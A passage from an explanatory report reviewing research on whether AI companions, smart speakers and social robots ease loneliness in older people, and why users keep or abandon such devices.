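An earlier survey from the same Stanford laboratory seems to contradict the Guangzhou result. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. In Guangzhou, the least connected respondents showed the largest difference in favour of AI. The most likely explanation is that the surveys compared different groups. All the Stanford participants used companions,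 so that survey could only compare one kind of user with another, as the Guangzhou analysis of dependence did.

Folk and Dunn, psychologists then both at the University of British Columbia, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports that when people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* adds that this effect appeared four months later, and that people who felt more isolated also went on to use chatbots more. On a broader measure of how connected people felt, less connected people went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots didn't significantly change how connected they felt. Repeated surveys are better than a single survey at showing what came first,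 but another event, such as a divorce, could still have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. This sample, too, was of adults in general rather than older adults specifically.

### A stranger or a chatbot

The most direct comparison of a chatbot with a person comes from an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, published in 2026 in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*. The participants were 296 university students in their first semester, not older people. The researchers randomly assigned each student to do one of three things every day for two weeks:

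- text another first-year student they didn't know;
- chat with "Sam", a chatbot designed to be a caring friend;
- write one sentence in a journal.

UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, was no better for loneliness than writing a one-sentence journal entry, though students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling.

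Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of kind words can't explain the result. However, students were more likely to reciprocate with a person, and Li thinks the reason for the result may be that students lacked the chance to give something back to Sam. An 85-year-old man who gets a lot of help from his family but is seldom asked for any might miss that chance even more than a student does. The experiment didn't test this idea, because it didn't vary how much the students could give.

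Li's experiment was also a harder test than the Tokyo trial because its comparison group kept a daily journal, while the Tokyo comparison group had nothing to do. If the 37 people in the Tokyo comparison group had been asked to write a sentence each day, the gap between the groups might have been smaller. In both experiments, loneliness fell among the people who received messages written by another person, but neither showed that messages written by software could do the same.

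AI companions can relieve loneliness in the moment. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), measured people's loneliness before and after 15 minutes spent with a chatbot, with another person, watching YouTube videos or doing nothing, and found that AI companions reduced it during the session. Li's students also felt better after talking to Sam, but they were no less lonely after two weeks. This is another reason to be cautious about results like the ElliQ survey's 80%, which came from asking people how they feel while the device is with them.

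Dunn doesn't assume that the student result applies to older people. She says students have plenty of chances to meet others, and a companion might be more useful to someone isolated. A first-year student can walk into a common room, but for a woman who can't manage the stairs, the alternative to a chatbot may be the television. The experiment also suggests a cheaper remedy than a robot, since the stranger at the other end was just another new student. An older person could text or ring another older person in the same way, though nobody in these studies tried it.

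### Substitute or supplement?

According to the substitution view, an AI companion takes the place of human company. Evenings spent with a chatbot leave less time for friends. Loneliness also pushes people to call someone, and a companion that dulls the feeling could weaken that push. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else but are no replacement for better food.

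On the supplement view, a companion fills hours when nobody else is available, and it sometimes leads to more contact with people. *Like another human being in the room* describes Jack, a 92-year-old who had moved into supported accommodation after his wife died. They had been together for 76 years. He played Scrabble with other residents in the afternoons and saw his family every week, but after the evening meal everyone went to their rooms and he felt completely alone. He used a smart speaker for music, the radio, games and help with crosswords, and after eight weeks he said he felt less lonely because he could talk to it. If he was still playing Scrabble with the other residents, the speaker had replaced little human contact.

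The supplement view fits the Tokyo result best, since loneliness fell while contact with other people stayed about the same. It also explains why the gap between users and nonusers in Guangzhou was widest among people with the fewest contacts, and why participants in the Echo study felt slightly better supported by friends and family. Richard, for example, used his Echo to reach his niece.

Substitution better explains why the most engaged Character.AI users spent less time with other people, and why more chatbot use was followed by more emotional isolation in Folk and Dunn's surveys. If dependent users in Guangzhou had let friendships go, substitution may also explain why they were lonelier.

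The substitution and supplement views can each explain much of the other's evidence. People who think companions replace friends can argue that four weeks in Tokyo were too short for friendships to fade, while people who think companions supplement friends can argue that Character.AI's heaviest users turned to chatbots because they already had few friends. Both views also fit the students who got no lasting benefit from Sam. They had potential friends all around them, so a supplement had little to add, and Sam may have been a poor substitute.

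Whether a companion replaces human contact may also depend on how much contact a person already has. A man who sees nobody from one week to the next has none to replace, but a woman whose sister rings every Sunday could lose those calls, particularly if they are hard work and the chatbot is always agreeable.

An AI companion might also lead relatives to call or visit less. Someone who knows that their mother has one may worry less about leaving her alone. The Tokyo robot let families type messages for it to speak, and a son who sends one every morning may feel that he has kept in touch and put off going to see his mother.

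## Why do older people keep talking to a companion, or stop?

A companion can relieve someone's loneliness, or take up time they would have spent with friends, only while they keep using it. Researchers can observe whether people keep using one in studies lasting weeks or months, but not with a questionnaire after one session. Most of these longer studies tested voice assistants or scripted robots, so they are better evidence of what puts people off those devices than of how long anyone will keep talking to an LLM.

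Older people often give up a companion gradually. *MeBo Leaves a Piece of You Behind* cites an early paper on the subject, "Alexa Is a Toy" (2020), in which Milka Trajkova and Aqueasha Martin-Hammond explored why older adults use, limit or abandon the Amazon Echo. Limited use is easy to miss, because a woman who used to chat to her Echo and now only times eggs with it would still count as a user, even though it is no longer company for her.

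### Eight weeks with an Echo Dot

In *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She’s Gone*, Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) gave 13 people in the American Midwest an Echo Dot and a smart light bulb. All lived alone, were at least 60 (average age 76) and had never used a voice assistant. The researchers installed everything, taught the basic commands and checked in every week. After eight weeks they interviewed the participants, who kept the devices.

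Most participants were hesitant at first, but by the end 11 of the 13 were completely comfortable with the Echo Dot or relied on it daily. They set alarms to take their tablets, timed their cooking, checked the weather, played music and kept grocery lists. Some valued it for safety. One woman realized she could light a dark part of the house by voice and avoid falling over a chair. Another participant, who said "I am not going to go without it", was thinking of buying a smart plug to control the television upstairs.

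All 13 participants described the Echo Dot mainly as a tool, hardly any thought of it as company, and 12 said their sense of social connection had not changed. The paper's title comes from a participant who wanted to go on talking after Alexa greeted them personally, but the device handles one command at a time and doesn't keep track of the conversation. Another had hoped for "more of a person feeling". Scores on a short loneliness questionnaire improved over the eight weeks, but the researchers do not claim that the device caused this.

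Twelve participants still liked having the companion in the room, though the company it provided was modest compared with a visitor's. One said hello to it when they came in and described its "good morning" as "signs of life". During a bad moment, the same person asked it for something good and felt better after hearing a story about land in Rhode Island becoming a nature reserve.

Wording was the main nuisance. One woman found that "cancel the alarm" deleted an alarm she had set to repeat, while "turn off the alarm" only silenced it. When she asked how to spell "puree", she got "parade". Such misunderstandings frustrated eight participants. Seven learned to rephrase, and some gave up on particular tasks while continuing with others.

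Younger relatives considerably influenced how participants used voice assistants. Children or grandchildren had introduced five participants to them, and six found new uses by watching their families. One woman's daughter told her to ask for music, and they played "The Wheels on the Bus" and the hokey pokey. Another participant had a dance party with a son and grandson. Some of the pleasure people got from the Echo Dot therefore came from being with family.

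The researchers also helped participants, with a home visit and eight weekly check-ins that few people who buy an Echo Dot get. One participant said that setting up the device alone would have been very frustrating. All the participants were white, 12 were women, and the researchers recruited them at senior centres, where people already go out and meet others. A housebound person without family nearby might find the device harder to learn, and might also want to use it for more than grocery lists.

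### After the novelty

A participant in Tang and colleagues' study said she had only really got into using the Echo Dot in the last few weeks. In a four-week trial, she would have looked like a half-hearted user. More often, use starts high and falls.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, analysed the first 60 days of logs from 64 people aged 70 or over who had Hyodol, a soft talking doll designed to resemble a grandchild. The logs recorded how much people stroked it, held its hand and used its songs, quizzes and exercises. Software then grouped people by how their use changed over time. For 51 of them, stroking and hand-holding fell sharply within 21 days, while the other 13 kept it up much more steadily. Use of the songs and quizzes fell sooner. It had dropped sharply after five days for 49 people, and by day 41 average use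 was very low even among the keener 15.

The 13 steadier users were older (83 on average, against 78) and spent more time alone, as one would expect if people turn to the doll for company. But the researchers compared 16 characteristics, so some differences would appear by chance, and neither of these was statistically significant once they allowed for that. The decline may be steeper than it looks, because the researchers left out 16 of the original 80 people, some for faulty sensors and some for not completing the surveys. People who had lost interest were probably less likely to complete the last survey.

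People can use a companion less without losing interest in it. They try everything in the first week to find out what the device does. Someone who then settles on the weather and the morning alarm uses it less but has found the features they want.

Average use can also hide differences between people. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of Smart Speakers in Behavioral Intervention Research*, older adults followed an exercise programme on a smart speaker, and their average use fell by about half after the first six weeks. Researchers telephoned everyone weekly during those six weeks, which probably kept use up. Nine people used the programme less than once a week throughout, while four used it more than four times a week at first and more than twice a week afterwards.

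Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues also found that individual use varied widely in the first month of their study, *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*. They gave 20 people a Google Nest Hub, a smart speaker with a screen, which all of them expected to be useful and easy to use. Participants made an average of 6.3 requests a day, with a standard deviation of 10.8, so a few people must have made a large share of the requests. Speech recognition caused problems, and some participants were out too often to use the device as much as they had planned.

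*Longitudinal Coadaptation of Older Adults With Wearables and Voice-Activated Virtual Assistants*, a review of trials lasting from about six to 16 weeks, reports that people kept using the technology. In one trial, use peaked at seven in the morning and nine at night, when people were getting up and going to bed. Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues interviewed ten residents of a long-term care community who had used Alexa for at least a year, after a training programme that encouraged them to explore it. The residents used Alexa in their daily routines, to improve their mood and when socialising. We can't tell from these interviews how common steady use is, because the researchers chose only people who had kept using Alexa. University of Michigan's *Alexa, set the alarm for me to take my medication* (2023) reports that older people used the devices more when they had training and flyers with instructions.

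### Robots that people kept and robots they gave back

The clearest evidence on stopping comes from a trial that lent Hyodol dolls to 41 Korean immigrants aged 65 or over in the north-eastern United States, most of them on low incomes (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024, *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots*). Six people returned the doll within a week. After four months the other 35 could keep it for free or return it, and 24 kept it.

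Lee and colleagues conclude that the keepers were more isolated and so got more from the doll. Their figures only partly support this. More than half of the keepers saw or heard from their children twice a year or less, while most of the returners had contact every three months. Nine keepers and no returners had a diagnosis of depression. But the two groups were about equally lonely, and the returners spent more time alone (19 hours a day on average, against 13). Ten of the 11 returners lived alone, compared with 15 of the 24 keepers, so living alone was evidently not enough to make someone want the doll.

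Even people who keep a robot may not talk to it much. *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025) reports that about 78 of 191 people aged 65 and over (40.8%) actively interacted with an assistive robot. The share depends on what counts as active, since some people enjoy a robot without talking to it. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Bridging the Digital Divide with AI*, counted only conversation and found that 44.6% of Hyodol users talked with the robot at all over 90 days. By either measure, more than half of users interacted with the robot little or not at all.

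People have little reason to talk to a robot that can't respond to speech. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* (2025) describes a trial with 90 older adults receiving care, relatives and professional carers in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands. For two to six weeks, a robot called Misty stood on a table and spoke reminders and suggestions that carers had entered. It could not respond to speech, so people had to answer on a tablet. Some Dutch participants also tried Lizz, an on-screen character with the same functions.

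Nearly everyone wanted to talk to the robot, but people compared it with Siri or Google Assistant and were disappointed within days. "I keep on chatting to her, but she does not respond," one Dutch participant said. The researchers ranked interactivity and personalisation highest among six things that shaped people's experience. Personalisation partly meant getting the timing right. One woman's medicine schedule depended on when she finished dinner, but the reminders could not adjust for that. The Dutch team also added messages about people's interests, such as their favourite sports teams.

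Despite these complaints, many older participants enjoyed having the robot, gave it a name and expected to miss it. Others were ashamed of it because it suggested to visitors that they needed care. Several said it would be more useful to someone frailer, and one Dutch participant called it "not relevant yet". The researchers took the robots away at the end, so the trial can't show who would have kept using one.

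### Friend or machine?

People often describe a companion inconsistently. In *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers*, older users' descriptions include "he is a friend" and "a useful tool for knowing what is going on". *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups* notes that older users often liken Hyodol to a friend or grandchild. Tang and colleagues' participants called Alexa "she" but insisted it was only a gadget.

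A person's feelings about a companion can also change. One man in the Korean American trial first thought of Hyodol as "smart" and later told it stories of his childhood as if it were his grandchild. One woman grew less fond of it. "I adored Hyodol at the beginning," she said. "But it repeats the same words. Then I realize it's a robot." She presumably always knew it was a robot, but the repetition made it hard to forget that and enjoy its company.

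Affection for the doll did not determine whether people kept it. One woman who gave it back said that her heart warmed when it called her grandma, and another said it was like cradling a baby. Seeing it as a grandchild could also be a burden, since some users felt guilty when they had no time to play with it. People who saw their Echo Dot as a tool, by contrast, came to depend on it. Users can repeat a command if a tool fails to set an alarm, but hearing the same thing every afternoon from a doll they see as a grandchild is harder to live with.

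### What LLMs have changed

In *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2027), based mainly at Georgia Tech and Northeastern University, compare their home studies from before and after LLMs. They had earlier given Google Home speakers to 26 older people with mild cognitive impairment, each paired with a care partner. They used the number of interactions as a sign of success until they noticed that some of the heaviest users were unhappy and were repeating commands that had failed.

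In a 20-week study of medicine reminders with seven pairs, about 38% of people's interactions arose from misunderstandings, often because someone wanted to know why the reminder had come. Participants asked "Are you sure I have not taken it?" and explained changes to their routine, but the system could not use their explanations. Another participant mentioned a 49th wedding anniversary, asked for gift ideas and heard "I don't know how to help with that". Each of these exchanges would appear in a log as use. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) describes a tool built to record the sound around Alexa in people's homes, because ordinary logs leave out users' reactions and interruptions.

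The team's new study places an Echo Dot with an LLM program called Robin in the apartments of older people who live independently within an assisted living community. Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident chose, and can mention the weather, reminders and events in the building. Some conversations with Robin last more than five minutes and dozens of turns, whereas those in the earlier studies were usually a single command.

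This makes use harder to interpret, because a resident who listens to the morning check-in without needing to reply leaves the same log as one who was in the shower and didn't hear it. One resident asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" Expectations have also risen since 2019, when few people would have thought to complain about how a smart speaker discussed a book. A former English teacher said that Robin discussed her book like "a student who used SparkNotes", a series of study guides that students read in place of the book.

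The Robin study is still at an early stage, and it differs from the Google Home study in more than the language model. Its participants don't need to have cognitive impairment to take part, and Robin speaks first, which Google Home did not. The long conversations of the first weeks may also fade, as Hyodol's did. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) gives a little more evidence that older people can keep up such conversations, with 473 sessions that averaged 19 turns and six minutes. Participants rated the assistant slightly more useful after the first day. But the sessions were part of a study programme, so they don't show how often people would have started one unprompted.

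LLMs have probably removed some of the old reasons for stopping. *Detection of depression risk among older adults using home-deployed socially assistive robots* describes a newer Hyodol that holds open conversations through a GPT-based model and can be interrupted. The woman who tired of hearing the same words might have kept that version. A better model would do less for people who disliked a doll speaking without warning.

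### A full life

Some people stop although they like the device and can work it. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Co-STAR*, placed a Misty robot, which could hear them, in the homes of nine people with dementia, aged 59 to 98, for a week. Each day it was meant to lead a half-hour session of pictures, sayings and questions to stimulate memory and conversation. Although it was a therapy robot rather than a companion, one woman chatted to it in the morning and sometimes before bed.

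Georgia, a 78-year-old former doctor, joined partly because she had seen what dementia did to a close friend. She found the system easy and talked to it for 65 minutes in her first session, more than twice the planned length. She never did another session. Her grandchildren were visiting, she had just moved house, and some of her belongings were still at the old one. She had thought the robot would stay for a month, and asked to have it back when the children returned to school.

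Judging by the number of sessions Georgia did, the robot seems to have failed with her. A longer trial might have shown that she used it regularly in term time, or that something else always came up. Ray, an 83-year-old geologist who did five sessions, already had children, friends and carers, and said it "would be a different story" if he lived alone.

Help mattered here even more than it did with the Echo Dot. The nine participants missed a total of 37 days, 10 of them because a carer wasn't there to help. Henry, aged 98, did no sessions because he lived alone and his children came only occasionally. Priscilla, 94, also lived alone, but she did five sessions with her daughter working the tablet.

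### Faults, no use and no need

People stop for roughly three kinds of reasons. The device may have faults, such as mishearing. It may work but offer nothing the person can use. Or the person may not need it, because their life is busy or they feel it is meant for someone worse off. The table sorts the reasons people gave Lee and colleagues for returning Hyodol. People could give more than one reason, and a few reasons could go in a different row.

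| Reason for returning the doll | Within a week (6 people) | After four months (11 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Faults: its sound, recorded messages, functions, upkeep or breakdowns | 3 | 12 |
| No use: poor health, nothing relevant to immigrants, "not good for me" | 2 | 5 |
| No need: too busy, or better suited to others | 6 | 5 |

People who stopped using the doll early mostly didn't need it, while those who stopped later mostly complained about the doll itself. This makes sense because a busy person knows within days that they have no time for it, but it takes longer to tire of recorded messages.

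Most of the faults people found with the doll involved understanding or interruption. Of the 12 complaints after four months, four were about recorded messages, which did not respond to what the person had said, and five were about the sound. People who lived alone found the doll's sudden remarks especially disturbing. One woman switched it off because it talked at the same time as the television.

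None of the 17 people who returned a doll gave fear of losing human contact as a reason. In the European trial, only two professional carers raised this fear. Some people did stop because they already had human company and preferred it. Georgia, for example, chose her grandchildren over the robot and had no need to worry that it would replace them. Studies of people who gave up a device are poorly suited to finding this fear, because people with less company have more reason to feel it and less reason to stop.

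Some reasons fit none of the three groups. One is a carer's absence, which led to 10 missed days in the dementia trial. Technical failures or trouble with the tablet led to another 14, lost interest to seven and competing priorities to six. Lack of internet access is another obstacle. In *Using Smart Speaker Technology for Health and Well-being*, 28 of 39 older people kept their smart speaker after the study. Eight of the 17 who had no internet access beforehand gave up the speaker, compared with three of the other 22.

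### Does stopping show distrust?

ElliQ's makers judge how much people trust the robot by how much they talk to it. If this measure were accurate, people who stop talking to it would trust it least.

Older people who stop using a companion seldom give distrust as the reason. Only one of the 11 people who gave up a smart speaker cited privacy. The Korean Americans who returned the Hyodol doll found it no more scary, awful or dangerous than those who kept it, and both groups gave it almost the lowest possible score for these qualities. But the returners rated it much lower on a combined measure of competence and warmth (3.17 out of 5, against 4.59), although the paper's abstract reports no such difference. One item in that measure was "reliable", so the returners may have had less trust in the doll's performance. They may also have rated it lower because they had decided to return it.

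Stated reasons can also hide distrust. Akinrintoyo and Salomons list Julia, who stopped after three sessions, among those who lost interest, but elsewhere they say she withdrew over privacy, having asked, "Is my name going to be everywhere?" None of the eight people who answered a questionnaire at the start reported negative feelings towards robots. Yet when asked whether he could trust a robot, Ray said, "No. Definitely not." He still did five sessions, always with a carer present, so his attendance may reflect his family's wishes more than his own.

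All these people had accepted a device in their homes. The most distrustful presumably refused one, so studies of why people stop do not include them. Among those who accept, distrust may show more in what they say to a companion than in how often they use it. The CareCall user who began answering "I'm doing alright" still took its calls, so counting them would not have shown that he had stopped confiding.
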